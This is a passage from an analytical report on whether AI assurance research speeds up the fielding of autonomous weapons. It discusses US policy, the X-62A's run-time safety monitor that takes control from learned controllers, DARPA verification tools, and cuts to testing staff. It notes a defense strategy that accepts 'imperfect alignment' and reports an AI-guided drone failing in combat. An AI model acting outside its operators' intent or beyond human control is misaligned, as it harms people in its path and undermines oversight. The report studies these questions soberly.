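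| Property | Definition in the memorandum | What it might mean for the tank drone |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | It finds the right tanks in the weather and terrain it was built for |
| Robustness | Keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions" | It still works in fog or under jamming |
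| Steerability | Being able to "shape the internal behavior" of a system so that it works towards chosen goals | Its makers can get it to pursue those tanks and nothing else |
| Controllability | Being able to watch what a system does and what comes of it, and to "take corrective action" | An operator can see that it has gone astray and call it off |

These are close to the aims of the research described in the previous section. Run-time monitors, for example, help make a system controllable, and safe reinforcement learning helps make it reliable. The definitions concern whether a machine works and follows commands, and none of them mentions the people it might harm. A separate requirement that the AI operate lawfully covers civilians.

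In section 5(d) the president orders agencies to "prioritize the R&D of technologies that enable" these four properties. The order appears under the heading "Building Capacity for AI Adoption". The same part of the memorandum gives the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI. Developers would then know what evidence to provide.

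The memorandum is the plainest official statement that safety research serves adoption. In it, the president wants AI in use faster, makes four safety properties a condition of using it, and orders research on those properties to build the capacity to adopt it. A researcher who makes learned controllers easier to verify is doing the kind of research the president ordered, whether or not they had weapons in mind. But the memorandum is evidence only of what the government hopes research will do, not that research has brought any weapon into service sooner. It also covers every kind of national-security AI, most of which is not weapons.

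The memorandum also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Small Wars Journal (2026) observes that it drops the several layers of pre-deployment review that its predecessor required. The Council on Foreign Relations, however, reads the four properties as a precise standard, under which the government tests a system before deployment and monitors it in use. A government in a hurry can try to get safety evidence faster or settle for less of it. The less evidence it requires, the less safety research affects the pace of fielding. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy suggested that the US government might settle for less.

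### The overdue revision

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. No revised text had become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. Basumallik and colleagues note that a law for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so Congress may learn what a revision changes before the public does.

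The Pentagon meanwhile wants its new drone headquarters to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The milestones she lists include new career fields for robotics and the choice of a commander, but not a revised directive.

A week after the president signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgment. One of his six questions was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon drone organisation, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He also argued for caution on military grounds, saying that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in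 an allied country if an accident killed that country's soldiers or civilians, and that an enemy could try to cause such an accident by manipulating a badly tested weapon. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June. He had received none when he spoke to NOTUS, a Washington news site, the week after sending the letter.

The directive does not require an operator to be "in the loop", although an unnamed Pentagon official gave an assurance in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that an operator always has been under it. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to put reliability first. If he is right, much of the demand for safety evidence comes from the people who will use the weapons, and that demand would continue under a weaker directive.

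Congress may limit the Pentagon's discretion over fielding autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June, would put the senior review into law. The Pentagon could then no longer change that requirement by rewriting its own directive. The bill would also set testing criteria and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to maintain a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee still supports using autonomous weapons, and its text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

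The House version would require less. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack, according to Basumallik and colleagues. They also note that the Senate text does not directly address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Congress was still working on the legislation at the start of December, and the final text may differ from both versions.

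The Senate committee would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. If Congress adopted both, a much smaller staff would have more to check, so either weapons would wait longer for approval or the office would examine each one less closely.

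### Has the review ever stopped a weapon?

The public record doesn't show whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop which weapons had undergone or would undergo the review. Just Security infers from the directive that the military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and says it is aware of no report to the contrary. The Pentagon has not directly confirmed this.

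The 2019 statement is hard to interpret. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* described the review under the original directive as "incredibly rigorous". A programme manager who expects such a review has good reason to keep an operator's approval in the design, so the demand for evidence may have held autonomous weapons back without officials refusing one. But the armed services would also have had nothing to submit if they didn't want such weapons or couldn't yet build them.

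The Pentagon can also demand less evidence in practice than its written requirements suggest. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects using AI do not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons that recognise targets. Directive 3000.09 makes consistency with the Pentagon's AI principles a condition of approval, although the finding is not about the senior review itself.

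Congress should now be getting better information. The fiscal 2025 defence law requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 law also requires the Pentagon to send the defence committees an unclassified notice within 30 days of waiving the directive, giving the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. Frequent waivers would suggest that the Pentagon skips the review when it wants a weapon badly enough.

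## Has assurance research sped up military programmes?

The best evidence that assurance research has sped up military programmes comes from one American test aircraft, the X-62A. Engineers have been able to fly and revise learned controllers on it very quickly because an onboard safety system takes control from the software when something goes wrong. But that system is older than almost all the research described above, and it sped up testing rather than fielding.

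### The X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 fighter. The US Air Force Test Pilot School in California has used it for more than two decades to evaluate flight controls, because it can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, chose it for Air Combat Evolution, a programme begun in 2019 to develop air-combat AI that pilots will trust. At first the programme's AI systems flew only in simulators, where one beat an experienced F-16 pilot in August 2020.

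AI controllers then flew the real aircraft on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. DARPA's controllers practised close-range dogfighting and the laboratory's practised combat beyond visual range, all against simulated opponents. Engineers could replace one team's software with the other's in minutes, and several times the two teams completed tests within hours of each other.

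In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet (about 600 m). Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers updated the flight controls overnight and flew them the next morning. That is very fast for software that can crash an aircraft. Kohler says machine learning was historically banned from this role because of the high risk and the lack of independent control.

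The X-62A has that independent control. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's safety system monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. This is a form of run-time assurance, similar to the Simplex arrangement, except that the backup includes a person.

Suppose engineers rewrite part of a controller overnight and accidentally make the aircraft pull up too hard. In an ordinary aircraft they would have to find the fault before take-off, but in the X-62A the fault sets off a safety trip, the pilot takes over, and the team loses one test run. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16, even though the school was handing the aircraft to "completely unproven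 robots".

An unnamed official in the laboratory's programme said the design of the safety trips was key to speeding up the tests. The team could fly a controller, update it with the new data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed Air Combat Evolution, said the aircraft's recent upgrade had brought full-scale flight testing forward "by at least a year".

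The school was still testing quickly in 2026. That April, the X-62A used an infrared sensor to find and intercept another aircraft in flight. It made 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* identifies the target as a crewed T-38 jet. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the ground tests for these flights and for a second set of experiments together took less than three months.

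### How much credit does safety research deserve?

The X-62A supports the first two links of the enabling claim, at least for testing, because a safety technique worked and removed an objection to letting learned software fly a fighter. It is much weaker evidence that recent research made the difference, since the aircraft would have had its safety trips even if nobody had published a paper on safe reinforcement learning since the late 1990s. Engineers proved the trips at that time, long before anyone trained a deep neural network to dogfight. The team that upgraded the aircraft in 2022 left them unchanged, a decision Gray called "hugely important".

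Newer safety work played some part. Breaking Defense reported in April 2024 that the Air Combat Evolution team also wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot itself. The second set of experiments in 2026 included "enhanced safety rules" to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its users set. Neither account reports any time saved by this work.

Hefron credited the year he estimated was saved to the upgrade, which gave the aircraft more computing power and let engineers install machine-learning software. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) explains how the upgrade saved time. The programme had planned to fly its controllers on smaller aircraft first, and the upgraded X-62A let it skip that phase. The safety trips were probably necessary for this, since few commanders would let unproven software fly a crewed fighter without them, but the aircraft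 already had them before the upgrade. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's version of Kohler's 2024 article, another official, the laboratory's Chris Ristich, credited multi-million-dollar investments in the aircraft and its test facilities.

Saving a year in testing may not bring a weapon into service a year earlier. Suppose a drone's controller takes five years to develop and its airframe takes seven, with work on both starting at the same time. Better safety tools that cut the controller's development to four years would save money, but the drone would enter service no sooner because the airframe would still take seven. The tools would speed up its entry into service only if the controller took longer to develop than the airframe.

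The X-62A's safety system also depends on a pilot in the cockpit. The makers of an uncrewed weapon would have to replace that pilot with software, an operator on the ground or a simple automatic action. The flight test that Hobbs and colleagues proposed, on the X-62A or a Learjet, would have kept the existing safety trips and a safety pilot as backups for its barrier-function filter. A successful test would therefore show that the filter worked in flight, but not that it was ready to fly without a safety pilot.

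The people who say the X-62A saved time have an interest in saying so. Hefron ran the programme, Ristich's laboratory helped pay for the aircraft, and Kohler writes for the Air Force wing that tests it. Lockheed Martin, the source of the 27 intercepts, makes the sensor pod used in them. Their accounts of what happened are probably accurate, and Hefron's estimate deserves some weight because he could see his own schedule. But nobody ran the same programme on an aircraft without safety trips for comparison.

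The nearest thing to a comparison is the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet. Controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning flew it in July 2023, seven months after the first such flights of the X-62A. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the flight as the first by machine-learning software in the Pentagon's largest class of uncrewed aircraft. There was no pilot on board, so the testers relied on other precautions, including a formal hazard analysis before the flight. In this analysis, engineers list commands that would be dangerous if the controller gave them, failed to give them, mistimed them or held them too long.

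Because the XQ-58A team could learn from the earlier X-62A flights, the short gap between the two projects does not show that learned controllers would soon have flown a large military aircraft without the X-62A. The hazard analysis might have helped the team get permission to fly, or might simply have added to its work.

Access to test aircraft may now limit the pace more than safety does. The Test Pilot School wanted to choose three research projects to fly in fiscal 2027 and 2028 but received more than 30 proposals, according to the Ukrainian report *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (InternetUA, 2026).

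### Avoiding the ground

Unlike the X-62A's controllers, automatic ground-collision avoidance has gone into service. The system, which contains no machine learning, monitors a fighter's path and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes over and flies a recovery manoeuvre. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) treats it as an example of run-time assurance, with the human pilot as the untrusted controller.

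Skoog's NASA presentation, *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, traces the research back to an experimental F-16 in the 1980s. Its timeline of automation research also includes an "Automated Maneuvering Attack System", so engineers were thinking about automatic attack and automatic safety at about the same time. The Air Force began fitting ground-collision avoidance to its operational F-16s in 2014, about three decades later.

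Between 2012 and 2017, NASA engineers restructured the software so that they could adapt it to any type of vehicle, and began working with the civil aviation regulator to bring it to light aircraft and small drones. From 2015 they combined it with geofencing and automatic forced landings to give small drones more autonomy. A technique for protecting fighter pilots thus helped develop aircraft without pilots, as we would expect if the enabling claim were true. But this took a long time, and the later work was for civilian drones.

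The case also shows that armed forces may want a safety technique for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons. A system that stops pilots from flying into the ground is worth having even if the air force never buys an autonomous weapon. The system could later make such a weapon easier to approve as a side effect, but if the research had been withheld to prevent that, pilots would have died.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

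Assured Autonomy is a better test of newer research, because DARPA set it up to produce assurance for machines that learn. In DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the agency said that a lack of assurance limited trust in these machines and impeded their deployment in critical defence roles. After 18 months the researchers had tested their tools on three kinds of vehicle:

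| Vehicle | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small Boeing test aircraft | Taxiing along a runway with a monitor for obstacles and bad camera images | It steered round an obstacle, and stopped when the camera view was obscured |
| Light army vehicle | Following a planned path, with a verified method for telling ground from obstacles in laser scans | It detected obstacles much better than the baseline |
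| Undersea vehicle | Inspecting equipment on the sea floor without a map | It used much less time and energy, and did in one mission what would usually take several |

The undersea result is the closest to a military speed-up, but it concerned the length of a mission, and both the assurance tools and the vehicle's new learning software contributed to it. DARPA's programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said important work remained before the technologies would be ready for real-world deployment. The tools had to scale up, cover more hazards and cope better with changes in the environment.

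Collins Aerospace, which worked on the Boeing tests with Stanford and others, says that existing certification rules "will delay or prevent" the deployment of valuable military and civilian autonomous systems. The company was being paid to remove that barrier, so it had a reason to emphasise the problem. In the taxiing tests, its engineers simulated a defect in a learned component, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

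The programme also covered collision avoidance in the air. Collins engineers used Marabou, a program for verifying neural networks, to check a Boeing network for steering an aircraft away from others (Cofer 2023). The network turned away correctly when two aircraft were dangerously close and flying in the same direction. But contrary to its designers' intent, it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum permitted distance. Fixing a fault like this delays that version of the network, though it may save time later if the alternative is to discover the fault in flight.

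The programme's tools could have reached weapons developers fairly easily. Its researchers released them to the research community and planned to do so through a Pentagon platform too, according to *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*. The Pentagon's operational test office also listed the programme on its website (U.S. Department of Defense, *Assured Autonomy*, 2022). The listing shows that testers were interested, but not that they approved any weapon because of the tools.

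### From test aircraft to uncrewed combat aircraft

This research is most likely to affect fielding in the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is to supply uncrewed jets that fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that production could start before the end of the decade, and that a key problem was making sure people could trust the software to fly safely.

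The link from the X-62A to these aircraft is real but incomplete. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI controller had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The agency plans to use a group of these modified F-16s to develop AI for combat beyond visual range. It says the work "will enable" operations that include Collaborative Combat Aircraft, so more than three years after the X-62A's first AI flights, DARPA was still describing the benefit to the new jets as a future one. Its programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in war.

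Certification is one stage where assurance research could speed up fielding. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) call airworthiness certification one of the biggest obstacles to the operational use of neural-network controllers, and present run-time assurance as a path to the controllers' "rapid and safe introduction". One author works at the Air Force Research Laboratory.

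The usual argument for certifying an aircraft has the form

C and V, therefore P

where C stands for verified properties of the controller, V for verified properties of the vehicle, and P for the safety of the whole. For a large neural network, nobody can practically verify C. Rowanhill and colleagues propose

C′ and R and V′, therefore P

where R stands for verified properties of the run-time monitor. C′ and V′ are shorter lists of properties for the controller and the vehicle, because the monitor now does part of the work.

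They checked this idea against two sections of the American military's airworthiness handbook. Only two criteria in those sections were so hard for a neural network to meet in the usual way that they needed the new argument. One of them concerns software that contributes to hazards, and for that criterion the argument covers only the hazards that the monitor prevents. An engineer could use the argument to show that a jet won't leave its assigned area. Unless the monitor also has a fuel limit, the engineer would need other evidence that the jet won't run out of fuel.

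This is the clearest example of research written to get learned controllers into military service sooner. Rowanhill and colleagues describe the evidence an applicant would have to collect, but they don't report that an airworthiness authority has accepted such evidence. A certificate would cover only flight safety, so the aircraft would still need separate approvals for its weapons.

### Who funds the research, and who cites it?

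Test programmes show only where an institution chose to try a technique. Funding and citations give a broader but less precise picture of how safety research reaches armed forces. In American research on run-time assurance, military and academic work are hard to separate. Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory is first author of the flight-test proposal and a co-author of the training experiments by Hamilton and colleagues, the switching method of Miller and colleagues, and the certification argument by Rowanhill and colleagues. Her co-authors include researchers at Vanderbilt and the University of Illinois.

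Hobbs works in the laboratory's Autonomy Capability Team. Terry Wilson, a director in the same team, is deputy manager of DARPA's programme to fly AI in standard F-16s. An idea from one of these papers could therefore reach a fighter through a single team, but it is harder to say whether any did.

The papers draw on civilian work. Hamilton and colleagues trained their controllers with PPO and soft actor-critic, two popular general-purpose algorithms. Researchers at OpenAI published PPO in 2017, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced soft actor-critic a year later. Hamilton and colleagues also cite research on limiting average cost and on shields, much of it tested on simulated robots and simple games. Miller and colleagues compare their method with shielding and cite surveys of safe reinforcement learning. Hobbs and colleagues give wildfire monitoring and air-taxi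 traffic as uses for reinforcement learning, in the same passage as a simulated dogfight.

Some weapons research uses the methods more directly. For example, the strike planner that Bagci and colleagues built relied on published techniques for training within limits. Chinese researchers also publish openly on reinforcement learning for simulated air combat, often using PPO, which makes controllers more capable but has no particular connection with safety. It is much less clear whether Chinese weapons developers depend on published safety research, because they rarely describe the software of real weapons in public.

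### What the Pentagon asks researchers to do

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied the Pentagon's side of this relationship. They started with 46,175 calls for research proposals on an American government website and narrowed them to 7,187 Pentagon documents issued between 2007 and 2023. They used software to search and group the documents, then read selected ones closely.

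Widder and colleagues found that the Pentagon often ties "basic research" to military ends, even though it defines such research as having no specific application in mind. One fellowship invited "blue sky" proposals but required them to relate to long-term national security needs. Another call for basic research sought sensing methods that could help aim artillery. They argue that the label lets academics avoid moral questions about how the armed forces might use their work.

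They also describe a pattern they call "one small problem". In a call for research, the funder praises a technology, names a weakness that stops it from working in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix it. The weakness is often a lack of safety or reliability. In 2017 and 2018, calls referred to the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, and several told applicants not to use it at all. By 2021, one call predicted that autonomous systems would do many cyber tasks within ten years, while acknowledging that deep learning offers few guarantees about its behaviour. In 2022, DARPA asked for research on assured learning and reasoning and described trust as "key to DoD's success in adoption of autonomy". That call covered surveillance, logistics, planning and command, not weapons specifically.

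This is good evidence that the Pentagon pays for assurance partly because it wants to use more autonomous machines, but not that the funding has led it to use more. Widder and colleagues say their study is not quantitative and did not examine which contracts the Pentagon awarded. A call for proposals describes what an agency hopes for, and an agency asking for money has reason to describe a weakness as serious and fixable.

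Widder and colleagues also argue that influence runs both ways, because academics' interests shape what the Pentagon asks for. If so, the many official statements that a lack of assurance holds autonomy back may partly repeat what assurance researchers told the officials. Those statements would then be weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

### What citations and funding notes cannot prove

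A citation suggests only that an author knew of a paper. Authors cite work to give background, to criticise it or to show that their own method is better. Hamilton and colleagues cite many safe-reinforcement-learning papers, although they have doubts about the field's published results. Counting those citations as evidence of influence would credit methods that may not have helped anyone.

Citations also miss influence. A company that puts a barrier-function filter from a textbook in a drone has no need to cite anyone, and it may be unable to publish for commercial or security reasons. The research that matters most to weapons could therefore be the hardest to trace through citations.

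A funding note has a similar weakness. It shows that an armed force paid for some of the work, but not that the force used the results or that the work would have stopped without the money. Widder and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, so even a project there with no military purpose may have a military sponsor. A paper with no military funding can also be useful to a weapons developer.

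Showing that research brought a weapon into service sooner would require records from inside a programme. These might show that officials refused approval for lack of evidence, then changed their minds after engineers adopted a particular published method. Even then, the engineers might have found another solution a few months later without that method. The X-62A comes closest to having such records, and in them the credit goes to a safety system from the 1990s, a new computer and a pilot in the cockpit.

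## Is missing assurance what holds autonomous weapons back?

In 2025 and 2026 the Pentagon was in a hurry to field autonomous weapons, yet it cut the civilian posts in its operational test office by about half. If missing assurance were the main obstacle, a government in a hurry would hire testers and pay for better test methods. Pentagon leaders evidently saw testing more as a source of delay than as something they needed more of. They could be mistaken, and the main obstacle may not be the same for a cheap attack drone as for a jet that flies beside a crewed fighter.

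### Testing as a "blocker"

In a department-wide AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He doesn't define alignment, but AI researchers generally use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. If he means the same, he is accepting that some systems will do things their users did not want.

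Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth orders officials to eliminate obstacles in data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. They must weigh risks "as if we were at war". The under secretary for research and engineering is to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly, has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements" and can pass other obstacles up for immediate resolution. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of public release. The unclassified text calls for measuring speed, use and effect on missions, but not failures.

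The board can waive only the Pentagon's own rules. The law requires some operational testing of large programmes, so the board can't waive that. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not law, but it allows only the deputy secretary to waive its senior review, and Hegseth's strategy doesn't make clear whether the board could do so too. If Congress wrote the review into law, as the Senate committee proposes, the board couldn't waive it.

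This is strong evidence of how much risk the Pentagon's leaders will accept, though much of the strategy concerns commercial language models, data and office software. Only some of its seven showcase projects are about fighting, such as Swarm Forge, which pairs elite combat units with technology companies to test new ways of using AI in battle.

The strategy also contains some evidence that assurance does hold programmes back, since officials wouldn't need a board to waive test requirements that delayed nothing. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reports that Hegseth also complained about testing in a January speech at SpaceX, where he said that barriers such as testing were "now treated as operational risks". If he is right that testing causes delays, better test methods could shorten them, but a waiver also shortens them, immediately and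 without any research. Assurance can therefore be a real constraint on a programme even if safety research isn't the only way to remove it.

### Fewer testers, fewer programmes

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to drop every function that the law did not require. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and said that these functions affected "our ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

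The figures below come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |

The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes, but officials decided that the office no longer needed to oversee others.

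The gap is widest for weapons on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route that skips many of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of such programmes. By February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on this route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid some tests altogether.

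Former senior defence officials said the cuts to testing staff could speed up fielding but weaken independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The remaining staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", so their concern was unknown faults rather than delays. A shortage of testers delays a weapon only if it has to wait for testing. If officials can take it off the oversight list, it goes ahead, and troops may discover its faults in combat.

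GAO did not measure whether any weapon reached troops sooner because of the cuts. The armed services run their own tests, so a programme that leaves the office's list may still be tested.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. The obstacles he named were organisational: the Pentagon separates the people who buy equipment from those who fight with it, its forces adapt too slowly, and it has no career paths for specialists in robotic warfare. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes him as saying that Ukraine shows the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt".

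The two men setting up the command are Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has led the development of uncrewed systems. In their memo of 30 November, they planned to consult Congress by the end of the year about special powers to buy equipment, and to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. They wrote that if Congress doesn't legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent lists the milestones towards initial capability, which is due by 1 October 2027, and none of them concerns testing or safety evidence.

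The omission is weak evidence against the enabling claim. People who launch a new headquarters tend to talk about problems it can solve. The command will also handle remotely piloted drones, which don't need the senior review, so its founders could reach many of their early goals without fielding any autonomous weapons.

### What armies have used without waiting

Russia has used the V2U drone against Ukraine, apparently with software that can choose targets. Almost everything outsiders know about the drone comes from wreckage. They can identify its onboard computer that way, but not how many test flights came before, so they can't conclude that Russia didn't test it. Russia did, however, send such drones into combat without first satisfying any outside body that they were safe.

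The drone's crash into a wall in Zaporizhzhia is limited evidence of how much failure Russia accepts. If Ukraine's account is correct, the Russian army was willing to let AI choose a drone's final target even though the drone could not reliably avoid a wall. But one crash can't establish a failure rate, and something other than the software may have caused it.

Some Ukrainian drones steer themselves over the last stretch of the flight, after a pilot has chosen the target. Because these drones are only semi-autonomous, they are weak evidence of how much assurance Ukraine would want before letting a machine choose the target. Their makers also have little reason to publish failure rates that the Russian army could study.

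The United States has also relied on targeting software in war without good public evidence of its accuracy. During Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 air campaign against Iran, American forces used a system called Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). In the latest public test results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software may have improved a great deal since then. People approve Maven's targets, so it isn't an autonomous weapon, but its use suggests that American commanders at war don't always wait for published proof of accuracy either.

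### A shortage of testing capacity

The Pentagon's theory is that assurance speeds up the adoption of AI. In its 2022 plan for "Responsible AI", it argued that trust would do this by overcoming hesitancy, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published in October 2026. Officials told GAO that the division in charge was supposed to speed adoption through rigorous testing and monitoring.

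The Pentagon has not staffed the office as if it believed this. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. That month officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department. The armed services and agencies do much of the detailed work themselves, but three people is still a small staff for an office meant to guide them all.

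Kane and Chaudhry argue that this shortage is now what limits the military use of AI. They welcome the removal of many old rules but write that the new board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem". They say the Pentagon lacks skilled staff, computing power, usable data, independent methods of evaluation and quick security approvals. It often relies on tests supplied by the companies selling the software. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to settle who is accountable for AI oversight. By August 2026 the Pentagon had set up none of them, although all three deadlines had passed.

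Kane and Chaudhry also point out that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its showcase projects, so waivers alone were evidently not enough to get the projects ready on time. But they don't trace the delay to testing, and projects run late for many reasons. Most of their argument is about generative AI, such as chatbots and planning aids. Chaudhry works on AI safety at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the technology's risks.

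Kane and Chaudhry expect assurance to speed adoption mainly because "a commander only fields what has passed a test they trust". That is plausible for a tool that staff can ignore, as when an analyst catches a chatbot inventing facts and goes back to doing the work by hand. It fits less well with Maven, which commanders used heavily even though Kane and Chaudhry themselves say nobody can tell how many of its identifications were correct.

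A shortage of testing capacity is also different from a shortage of safety research. Hiring an engineer with a security clearance can take most of a year, and approving software for a government network can take twelve to eighteen months. A better barrier function would not shorten either process. Published research could help more with evaluation, where the Pentagon lacks methods as well as people. A verification program that let one engineer do the work of five would help an office that had just lost half its posts more than a fully staffed one.

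Other official bodies have tried to speed up testing instead of waiving it. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's test policies, including bringing testers in earlier and making more use of digital models of weapons. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The House Armed Services Committee wants to authorise regional test hubs in its defence bill for fiscal 2027. These proposals make sense only if better methods or facilities could shorten testing.

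The Pentagon has also lost at least one supplier over the reliability of AI, which Anthropic gave as a reason for keeping its models out of fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by approving more suppliers. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the number of companies approved to provide advanced AI on its most highly classified networks had risen from one to eight by May 2026. The Pentagon did not wait for Anthropic's doubts to be resolved, though the approvals don't show that any of the other companies' models were reliable enough for a weapon.

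### Chinese doubts about trust

Some of the evidence that distrust slows armed forces down comes from China. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts. Many worried that AI was not trustworthy enough for war, and they also named other obstacles, such as poor military data.

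The articles are useful evidence because their authors were writing for Chinese readers and had no obvious reason to reassure Americans. But experts who study a problem tend to think it important, and an article that calls AI untrustworthy doesn't show that the People's Liberation Army held back a particular weapon for that reason. The articles also predate the AI systems of 2026, so they are better evidence of what worried Chinese experts a few years ago than of what stops Chinese commanders now. If distrust still holds the Chinese military back, openly published safety research could help China as much as it helps the United States.

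### How much failure each kind of system can tolerate

Much of this evidence seems to conflict because it concerns different weapons. An army can use a drone that often fails if it loses little with each failure, but it can't accept frequent failures in a jet that flies a few metres from the army's own pilots.

The difference affects how much testing each system needs. Suppose a system may fail in at most a fraction p of its uses, and the testers want to be 95% confident that it meets this limit. If it never fails during the tests, the number of trials they need is

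n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which for small p is about 3/p. The limits in this table are invented to show the scale of the problem and are not official standards.

| System | Failures allowed | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap attack drone | 1 in 10 attacks | 29 |
| Uncrewed jet flying beside crewed ones | 1 in 100,000 flights | About 300,000 |
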